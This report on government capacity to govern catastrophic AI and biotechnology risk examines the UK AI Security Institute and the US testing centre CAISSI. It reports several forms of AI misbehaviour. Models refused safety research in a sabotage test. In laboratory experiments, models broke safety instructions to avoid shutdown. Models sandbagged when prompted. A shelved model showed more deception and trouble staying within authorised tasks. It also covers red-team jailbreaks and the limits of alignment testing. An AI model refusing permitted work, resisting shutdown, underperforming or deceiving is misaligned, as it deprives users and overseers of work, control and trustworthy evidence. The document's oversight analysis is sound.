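# State capacities needed to govern catastrophic risks from advanced AI and biotechnology

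## What state capacity means for catastrophic risk

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do. It consists of expertise, information, legal powers, money, and enough coordination for separate offices to act together. Political scientists developed the idea to explain why some states collect taxes and run schools well while others, often with similar laws, do not. Researchers and officials now apply it to preventing or surviving a catastrophe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) or biological research might cause. A government addressing these risks has to find out, for instance, what a new AI model can do before millions of people use it, or whether an outbreak began in a laboratory. Most governments lack the people and the powers to do this.

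### Making a rule and carrying it out

In *What Is Governance?*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2013) defines governance as a government's "ability to make and enforce rules, and to deliver services", whether or not the government is democratic. The definition leaves out the government's goals, so an authoritarian state can be better governed than a democracy with admirable aims. Fukuyama concedes that goals can't always be separated from how well they are carried out, since politicians sometimes give officials self-defeating tasks. He keeps the distinction because once goals count towards the quality of government, it is hard to know where to stop.

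Fukuyama defines state capacity in terms of a state's resources and the professionalism of its staff. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, Hanson and Sigman reviewed the competing definitions and found that many share one idea, the state's ability to implement its goals or policies. They divide capacity into the capacity to raise revenue, the capacity to coerce, and administrative capacity, which covers competent officials, technical skill, record keeping, monitoring and coordination. Most of the difficulty with AI and biotechnology lies in administrative capacity, since a rich state with a strong police force may still employ nobody who can examine an AI model.

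A postal experiment gives some idea of how far governments can fall short of the rules they adopt. For *Letter Grading Government Efficiency*, Chong, La Porta and colleagues sent ten letters to non-existent business addresses in each of 159 countries. An international convention requires all of these countries to return undeliverable foreign mail within thirty days. About 60% of the letters came back, after more than six months on average. Finland, Norway and Uruguay returned every letter within ninety days, while Egypt, Ghana and Honduras returned none in that time, and sixteen countries never returned any. *Building State Capability*, a book on why policies fail in developing countries, concludes that differences in written policy cannot explain these differences in performance, because the rule was the same everywhere.

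Returning a letter takes no special knowledge, and nobody has a reason to obstruct it. Supervising a company that understands its product far better than the supervisor does is harder, so the gap between rule and execution is probably at least as large there.

A government that does nothing about a danger may be unable to act, or it may have chosen not to. Fukuyama gives the example of taxation. The United States raised far more in the two world wars than in peacetime, so its peacetime tax rates reflect a preference and are poor evidence of the limit of its powers. By the same reasoning, a country without an AI law may have plenty of unused capacity, while a country with a detailed one may have no staff to read the reports companies must file.

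### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a national or global scale. It is existential if it could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Definitions vary. In U.S. law, under definitions enacted in 2022, a "global catastrophic risk" involves events serious enough to harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale, and "existential risk" refers only to human extinction. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a Chinese-led group of researchers, puts both kinds into a single category of widespread consequences that are difficult to reverse. For a government, the lower, national threshold makes more sense, because a government has to answer for a disaster that kills a hundred thousand of its citizens even if civilisation elsewhere carries on.

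The American statute's examples include severe pandemics and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess such risks in coordination with senior officials from more than a dozen departments and agencies, including Defense, Health and Human Services, and NASA.

Advanced AI could lead to a catastrophe through misuse, through accident, or because a system acts against its developers' intentions. Someone could misuse a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time, to plan a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. Accidents could happen because current systems invent facts and write faulty code, and people have less time to catch such errors when an AI agent plans and acts with little supervision. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues,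 2024) traces the third danger to how developers train these systems. Training rewards a model according to some measure of good behaviour, but the measure usually fails to capture everything the developers want, so the model can learn to pursue the measure instead of the aim behind it. Training data also cannot cover every situation, so a model may behave well until it encounters a new one. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goal might then resist correction, for example by copying itself across servers as computer worms do, until nobody could regain control of it.

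The evidence for these dangers is uneven. On misuse, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than demonstrating one. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report also notes the practical barriers to producing such weapons and substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds to the real-world risk. On loss of control, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes laboratory experiments in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. These experiments show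 that the behaviour can occur, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use or whether people would ever be unable to stop it.

Biological research can cause harm on this scale mainly because some pathogens spread from person to person without further help. States or terrorists could make one deliberately. Drew Endy, a senior fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, warns that people everywhere may one day be able to obtain "any toxin or pathogen" (The Washington Times, 2025). Accidents may matter as much. A researcher who picks up an infection at work can carry it out of the building before the first symptoms appear. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that policymakers have historically underrated the danger from the routine work of well-intentioned scientists, and mentions COVID-19 as a possible case (CNAS, 2024). Biology has no close counterpart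 to an AI system that works against its makers, because a virus has no goals, although it does evolve after its release in ways that nobody chose.

### What the two fields have in common

Both fields are dual use, meaning the same knowledge serves good and harmful ends. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has helped speed up drug design and vaccine development, and more than three million researchers use its predictions. A general ban on work like this would lead to avoidable deaths. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, likewise calls for stronger controls on biotechnology that do not stifle its many benefits. Governments therefore have to distinguish between users, purposes and levels of precaution, and for that they need people who understand the work.

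People with the relevant expertise mostly work outside government. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The United Nations panel finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. Biological expertise is spread more widely, across universities, hospitals and companies. In both fields, officials often depend for information on the organisations they are supposed to oversee, and they compete with them for staff. Because AI development is more concentrated, an AI regulator may need to understand a handful of very powerful firms, while a regulator of biological research has to keep track of a great many laboratories.

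The knowledge also goes out of date. One study cited by the panel found that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months, which is less time than it takes to draft a law. Ballesteros (2025) argues in *Learning as infrastructure* that a one-time degree or training course no longer gives public servants enough expertise, and that states need lasting links with universities and research laboratories. Bengio and colleagues concluded in 2024 that national institutions governing AI need the authority to act swiftly, as well as far more funding and talent than almost any current plan would give them.

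Governments can usually learn from their mistakes, which makes speed less important. Road safety improved because officials could count crashes and change the rules. Governments get no such second chance once a pandemic virus is circulating, or once a developer has published the weights of a powerful AI model (the numbers that make up the trained system), since nobody can recall the copies. The 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

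The 2024 paper resolves the dilemma in favour of early action because it considers being unprepared far worse than preparing too soon, but it does little to demonstrate this. The claim is plausible for expert staff and laboratories, which have other uses if the disaster never comes. It is less plausible for restrictions on research, which impose burdens every year whether or not the danger was real.

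### Four functions

Governments appear to have found it easier to create institutions than to equip them. World Internet Conference researchers used public information to compare how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks by August 2026. Most did relatively well on institutions and organisation, and worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting and sharing incidents. Even these results may overstate countries' preparedness, since public documents record much more of what a government has set up than of what it can do. *Building State Capability* describes a similar gap in Uganda, which scored 99 out of 100 for the quality of its anti-corruption laws in 2012, the same year that Britain suspended a large project there over a corruption scandal.

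The work that remains falls under four functions, and whether one agency or several should perform them is a dispute of its own.

**Testing** means finding out how something behaves before people depend on it, as crash tests do for cars. With AI it takes two forms. Capability evaluations examine what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone make a weapon. Alignment testing examines whether a model tends to act as its developers and users intend, including in situations that look unmonitored. Crash tests are an imperfect comparison for alignment testing because AI models, unlike cars, can increasingly distinguish a test from real use. Evaluations can also reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out.

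**Verification** means independently checking whether a claim is true and whether someone has met a duty. An inspector verifies a petrol seller's claim by pumping petrol into a measuring can and comparing the amount with the pump's display. For AI, verification would mean checking that a developer ran the safety tests it reported. For biology, it might mean comparing the contents of a laboratory's freezers with its inventory.

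**Attribution** means establishing who is responsible for an incident. In biological incidents, microbial forensics (the analysis of a microbe or toxin) can indicate whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate and where the material came from. Identifying the culprit usually also requires intelligence and circumstantial evidence.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) says that states need to know well in advance "who will act, and with what authority, resources, and expertise". The paper uses imagined scenarios to list what governments would need, and it distinguishes capability from capacity. In planning, a capability is one specific thing a government may need to be able to do, such as ordering a data centre to shut down a model, and capacity is how much of that ability the government has.

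### Five questions for any institution

An average for a whole state hides too much to be of use here. Fukuyama points to Brazil, where researchers have found "islands of excellence" among federal agencies of very mixed quality, and recommends measuring capacity agency by agency. The World Bank's *Rethinking state capacity* arrives at a similar position, with a framework that examines whether particular public institutions can carry out their particular mandates. For bodies that deal with catastrophic risk, five questions cover most of what matters:

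1. What function does the state perform?
2. Which body performs it?
3. What legal powers does that body have?
4. How many staff does it have, with what skills, and how much money?
5. What has been the result?

Fukuyama argues that how much discretion an agency should have depends on its competence. An agency staffed by professionals does better with broad discretion, which lets it experiment and respond to new conditions, while one full of unqualified political appointees needs tight rules. Even a highly competent agency can have too much discretion. The highly professional armed forces of imperial Germany and Japan ended up making their countries' foreign policy. A new agency in a technical field needs discretion from the start but may not yet have the staff to justify it.

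Results are the hardest to judge. Williams (2020), in *Beyond State Capacity*, objects that capacity describes what a bureaucracy could do, which usually differs from what it does, so a list of powers and budgets is not enough. But Fukuyama rejects final outcomes as a measure of government quality because they depend on much besides the government. Pupils' test scores, for example, depend heavily on their families. Outcomes are an even worse measure for catastrophes, which are so rare that an agency could do nothing useful for twenty years without one occurring. More immediate effects are better evidence, such as whether a developer changed a model after a government test, or whether investigators traced an outbreak to its source.

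## The UK AI Security Institute and alignment testing inside government

The AI Security Institute is the British government's laboratory for testing frontier models. Its staff look for dangerous abilities and for signs that a model might act against the people it works for, often before its release. Few governments have put as much money or technical talent into this work. But companies take part voluntarily, and the institute cannot stop them from releasing a model.

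### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 the government set aside £100 million for a team of specialists on the most capable AI models. It later named the team the Frontier AI Taskforce. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a meeting in Downing Street that year. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, recalls the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind saying that the pace of development had surprised even them. In November 2023 Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, announcing it at an international summit at Bletchley Park.

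Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who had chaired the taskforce, went on to chair the institute. He was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its value was approaching $900 billion.

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He told Parliament that the new name better described the team's work, which had always been to study serious risks with security implications. Other parts of the department handled free speech and bias. The institute now mainly studies cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar bodies, and Germany later formed its own AI Security Institute.

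### Money, staff and pay

The government's 2025 spending plans gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Those plans cover three years of day-to-day spending and four years of investment, so the institute would receive between £60 million and £80 million a year. By May 2026, The Star put the government's total backing at £360 million. The American testing centre was due to receive about $10 million that year. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million but did not say how many years it would cover.

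The Star reported that the AI Security Institute had roughly 100 employees, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The institute lists more than 100 technical staff and counts its policy and operations teams separately, so the newspaper's figure may cover only technical staff.

The institute pays up to £145,000 for posts below the most senior level. A large part of that is an allowance for technical specialists, because ordinary civil service pay would attract almost nobody with the right experience. The total is still far less than AI companies offer, and many of the institute's researchers turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Some describe the job as a government "tour of duty". This has worked so far, but people who take the job on those terms eventually leave, and the institute has to keep recruiting in a market where its rivals can pay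 ten times as much.

### Access without authority

AI companies give the institute access to their models by agreement. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing. It released its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. In October 2026 its scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the American government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

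The institute's researchers can question a finished model for as long as its developer allows, but they are not told how developers train their leading models. They therefore cannot check whether training rewarded the behaviour they are worried about. The institute also has no regulatory power, so a company that dislikes the results may release the model anyway.

The institute can tell a company about a weakness and see whether the company fixes it. Xander Davies leads the institute's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their flaws. The team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking advice. Davies says companies try to fix such flaws, report back and work with the team to strengthen their systems. Immediate effects like these are better evidence of capacity than a budget, although here the evidence rests on the word of the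 institute's own staff.

In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, drew a comparison with factory regulation. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills, and the law let them enter a mill and take action against its owner. The AI Security Institute has over a hundred experts for a handful of companies, but it has neither of those powers.

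### What changed under Burnham

Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and within days broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the institute. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for the institute and for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. A new AI Taskforce there, unrelated to the 2023 taskforce despite the shared name, drives overall strategy. Narayan now attends Cabinet but is not a full cabinet minister.

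Ball (2026) points out in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the Government Digital Service did its best work when it had the Cabinet Office's backing and could push reluctant departments to act. The institute's move could help it in the same way. Ball's larger worry is that AI policy has become fragmented. The business department oversees how firms adopt AI, the culture department has the government's AI incubator, and it isn't clear how much of this the AI minister runs from day to day.

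Within about five months, the three-year-old institute had a new department and new leaders. In May its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ. By November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung, who had helped build its research programme as chief technology officer, left that full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

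The institute's powers have stayed the same. In September, more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked Burnham to support a bill banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Ministers have promised to consider whether a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament could cover serious AI incidents and near misses, including cases where an AI system escapes human oversight. That would give the government more information after something had gone wrong. In October, Narayan made a request to the companies about releases: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

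### What the institute has found

Until late 2025, the AI Security Institute shared its results mainly with companies and other parts of government, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. By then it had tested more than 30 models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public account of two years of testing, and most of the trends it charts rise steeply.

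In early 2024, models completed about one in ten apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks. By late 2025 they completed about half, and that year the institute tested the first model that could complete some tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience. Models had overtaken researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge, and they helped untrained people succeed at laboratory work they could not previously have done. On simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

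Safeguards also improved, though unevenly. The red team got around the protections of every system it tested, but its experts needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later. This fits Davies's account of companies fixing what the testers find, but it doesn't show how much the institute contributed, because the companies have their own reasons to block such misuse and their own teams working on it.

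The figures for 2025 are already out of date. The report estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. According to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the institute's directors wrote to Burnham in November 2026 and put the doubling time at under five months as of February. They added that the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. A five-month doubling time multiplies task length by more than five in a year, compared with a little under three for an eight-month doubling time.

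### How an alignment test differs

Almost all of these results come from capability evaluations, in which the testers want the model to do its best. They give it a hard task, such as a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours, and count how many steps it completes. If the model completes the attack, the testers know it is capable of doing so.

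An alignment test examines what a model does when it has a choice. Testers build a situation in which the model could misbehave and may have an incentive to, let it work, and look for harm that nobody requested. Good behaviour is limited evidence of sound aims, because the model may not have met the circumstances in which it would misbehave, or may have noticed that it was being tested.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the Institute tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. They chose this risk because AI companies increasingly use their own models to write code and run experiments, including experiments meant to make later models safer. A model with the wrong goals could spoil that work while appearing to help.

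The model under test acts as a coding assistant inside an AI company, and a user asks it to do safety research. The researchers built the test on Petri, an open-source tool in which a second AI model plays the user and simulates the files and programs the assistant works with, and a third grades the transcript. They added software that imitates the working environment of a real coding agent. They varied the stated purpose of the research, the kind of task, how much freedom the model had, and whether it faced replacement by a successor.

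The researchers counted sabotage as failure, but not open refusal, since the user can see a refusal and find another way to do the work. They confirmed no cases of sabotage across four frontier models. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, both made by Anthropic, often refused to help. The stated objections were to the direction or scope of the research, or to the model taking part in its own training. A company would want to know about these refusals before relying on either model for safety research, and a count of sabotage alone would have missed them.

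### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails with some fixed probability *p* each time it runs, and testers see no failures in *n* independent runs. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

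(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

If a model completes 300 test runs without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. A model that fails once in a hundred runs on average would still pass all 300 about one time in twenty. Over a million uses, a 1% failure rate would mean about 10,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, because the bound is only the highest rate the test hasn't ruled out. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, testers would need three million runs without a failure.

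A bound of 1% might be acceptable for an annoying fault, but it is hardly reassuring for sabotage or an attempt to escape control, because a single success could matter more than all the harmless runs combined.

The calculation also depends on assumptions that real tests rarely meet. One is that the runs are independent. If 300 runs consist of ten scenarios repeated 30 times each, and a model tends to do the same thing whenever it sees the same scenario, the test may provide little more information than ten runs would. If the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the upper bound is about 26% of scenarios. Another assumption is that the graders catch every failure. If they catch only half, the 1% bound for independent runs doubles to 2%, and a model engaged in sabotage would by definition try to hide it.

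The test runs must also resemble real use. Testers can deliberately choose situations more tempting than any a normal user would create, and a clean result may then be stronger evidence than the formula suggests. But testers can only include temptations they have thought of. A model in use will encounter millions of situations that nobody designed, some of which last for days, while a typical test is much shorter.

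More runs do not help if the model can tell that it is in a test. If a model recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those, only 30 of the 300 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, and the bound for that conduct is about 10%. If it recognises every test, clean runs provide no evidence about its unobserved behaviour, however many there are.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues checked whether the models could recognise that they were being tested. The early version of Opus 4.5 remarked on being in a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did. When asked directly, both could to some extent tell test scenarios from real ones, but none of the four models could reliably distinguish transcripts of the simulated coding environment from records of actual use. The realistic setting therefore seems to have hidden the test reasonably well from the models of that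 time. Later models may be better at spotting it, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a lack of remarks is only weak evidence that the test went unnoticed.

Capability evaluations have a version of the same weakness. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) notes that the institute found models could sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted to do so. The finding shows only that models have this ability, which is very different from deciding to use it. If a model did underperform unprompted, a low score on a dangerous skill would no longer be reassuring.

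### Who acts on the results

Two decisions in the autumn of 2026 show how companies and outside reviewers judge such evidence. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, published its assessment of the claim in October as "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report". METR staff have since gained nearly the same access to Anthropic as its employees have.

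METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to their alignment training or to the safeguards around them. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

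This kind of reassurance is short-lived because it depends on what the models cannot do. Capability evaluations can measure that fairly well, but the British institute's own figures suggest that models are quickly gaining the abilities they lacked. Once models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, someone will have to show that they would not cause one, and METR's review found that the evidence for this was poor at one of the companies that has worked hardest on the problem.

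A failed alignment test is much more informative than a passed one, because a handful of clear failures can prove that a problem exists, while hundreds of clean runs cannot rule one out. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports". The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

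The tests, the standards and the decision were all OpenAI's. The company deserves credit for giving up a planned release, and its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. But if OpenAI had judged the same results acceptable, the AI Security Institute could only have objected. A government that wants such decisions to depend on something other than a company's judgement would need the power to see the results and to delay a release.

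### Paying for better methods

Because the available tests are so limited, the institute also funds outside researchers to improve on them. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, with more than £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control and acting as intended. By February 2026, contributions from OpenAI, Microsoft and others had brought the fund to £27 million. The fund supports university researchers who would otherwise struggle to work on the problem, and it costs far less than hiring them.

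It also means that a company whose models the institute tests is helping to fund the institute's grants. The government has accepted similar help elsewhere, with OpenAI and Anthropic to supply a new AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. None of this shows that the institute has softened a finding, and its red team continues to break the same companies' safeguards. But the institute already depends on those companies for access, and they could withdraw money as well.

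On 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) assessed current AI safety techniques for the government in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that these techniques "have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

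Prime Minister Burnham read that conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day. He wants the G20 to agree on principles for AI when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027, but has conceded that the world cannot wait that long to act. One of the principles is independent verification of how companies develop their models. The institute could not do that today because the companies do not tell it how they train their models.

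## The US testing centre: voluntary access, a small budget and disputed independence

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the American counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISSI should have an advantage over any foreign tester because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are all American companies. But it has far less money than the British institute and no more power over the companies. In 2026 it also lost two directors and stopped publishing its assessments of models.

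### Changes of name and mission

The Biden administration set up the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Lutnick also gave it a mandate more focused on national security and foreign AI.

The centre's third name followed an executive order of September 2026 that told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence". "Superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. CAISSI, however, tests the commercial models that companies are building now.

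Only the 2025 change seems to have altered the centre's work. The mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still fits Lutnick's mandate. The centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", look for hidden backdoors in foreign models, and defend American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. A NIST (2026) presentation in March listed five focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, promoting it overseas, tracking competition with China, deploying it securely, and protecting it from adversaries.

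None of the five is about models that act against their developers' intentions. The emphasis on demonstrable risks also suits misuse better than misalignment, which is much harder to demonstrate. Even so, the centre has kept people who understand misalignment, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

Two people familiar with the centre told the news site Transformer that it was still testing and studying frontier models as it had under Biden (*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). Because the centre has no basis in statute, a commerce secretary can rewrite its mission with an announcement. Several bills would provide that basis.

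### Testing by agreement

CAISI can test an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees. In 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before release, assessments afterwards, and research on capabilities and security. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the centre renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's directives. In May the Commerce Department removed its description of the three agreements from its website without explanation.

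The centre leads unclassified tests and works with the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. These ties give developers one good reason to agree to testing, since no company knows everything those agencies know about weapons and foreign hackers.

Models with published weights are much easier to examine because anyone can download them. CAISI evaluated two Chinese models without needing anyone's permission: DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and later GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June.

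CAISI also writes guidance on testing. Early in 2026, NIST invited comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to another document, listed in NIST's news, evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether a bound such as the rule of three applies.

There is little public evidence that the tests change what companies do. Transformer noted in July that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none from CAISSI. CAISSI may have passed on findings that the companies kept private, though the same companies published at least some of the British institute's findings.

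A company can legally refuse to take part, and CAISSI cannot delay its model. Other parts of the government have powers that can keep a model off the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable that in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw both. The department lifted the controls by the end of the month, when Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's security plans, according to a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*.

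CAISI seems to have run its own tests only days before the withdrawal. Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A developer therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with Washington, but it cannot predict what a refusal or a bad test result would lead to.

### How the June 2026 order divides the work

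Much of the federal government was unprepared for Mythos. Weeks after its release, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend the country's power, water and banking systems, still had no access to it. Trump responded on 2 June by signing the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gives the main tasks to the Treasury and the security agencies.

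| Body | Main tasks under the order |
|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Helps build a classified test of models' cyber abilities; its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" |
| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share and fix software flaws; helps develop the classified test and the rules for early access |
| CISA, in the Department of Homeland Security | Helps develop the test and the access rules; directs the cyber defence of civilian agencies |
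| Commerce, through NIST | Advises on the test and the access rules |

Developers can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that the relevant section does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

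The order does not mention CAISI, although the centre was already testing models for cyber risks. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, by Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, describes a dispute over this, in which OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to run the evaluations. The NSA has some of the government's best cyber specialists and can use secret intelligence in its tests, which a measurement agency would find hard to match. But outside researchers cannot check a classified test, and foreign customers may not trust an intelligence agency's assessment of an American product.

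The larger gap is that only a model's cyber abilities determine whether it is a covered frontier model. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme, and CAISI's voluntary agreements would be the main route to testing it.

Some of the agencies with larger roles are also short of capacity. CISA lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, and the Treasury had done little work on AI policy before Mythos. The NSA's AI centre reportedly works with CAISSI on evaluations, so some of CAISSI's expertise may reach the new process informally. In July the White House launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle. The Commerce Department was among the participants, but the announcement did not name CAISSI.

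### Leadership and independence

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISSI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and accounts attribute his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards that company. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, took over and resigned in July after about three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that his resignation left CAISSI without a permanent head. The director of NIST has since also been CAISSI's acting director.

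In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer, and by August members of Congress were asking why. But the centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out in mid-June, so the halt either came late in the month or had an exception.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

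The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November, in a story published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics worry that the White House or the technology industry could get inconvenient findings softened or suppressed. The removal of Burns and the halt to publication both support this concern, though neither proves that anyone has changed a result. Outsiders cannot check unpublished results. The British institute, by contrast, released its findings on Mythos within days.

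Others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible because the people deciding what to do about Mythos in June were mostly in or around the White House, and the centre's independence had not given it much influence over them. In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as AI "czar" to coordinate policy. An expert who can attend policy meetings may achieve more than one who publishes a careful report from outside.

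Both readings may be right, since an adviser can gain influence by giving up the freedom to contradict the president in public. So far the evidence that the centre has lost independence is stronger than the evidence that it has gained influence. Its annual allocation was still $10 million in November, and none of its tests is publicly known to have changed a decision. The centre could gain influence by monitoring AI companies, which Trump asked in September to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

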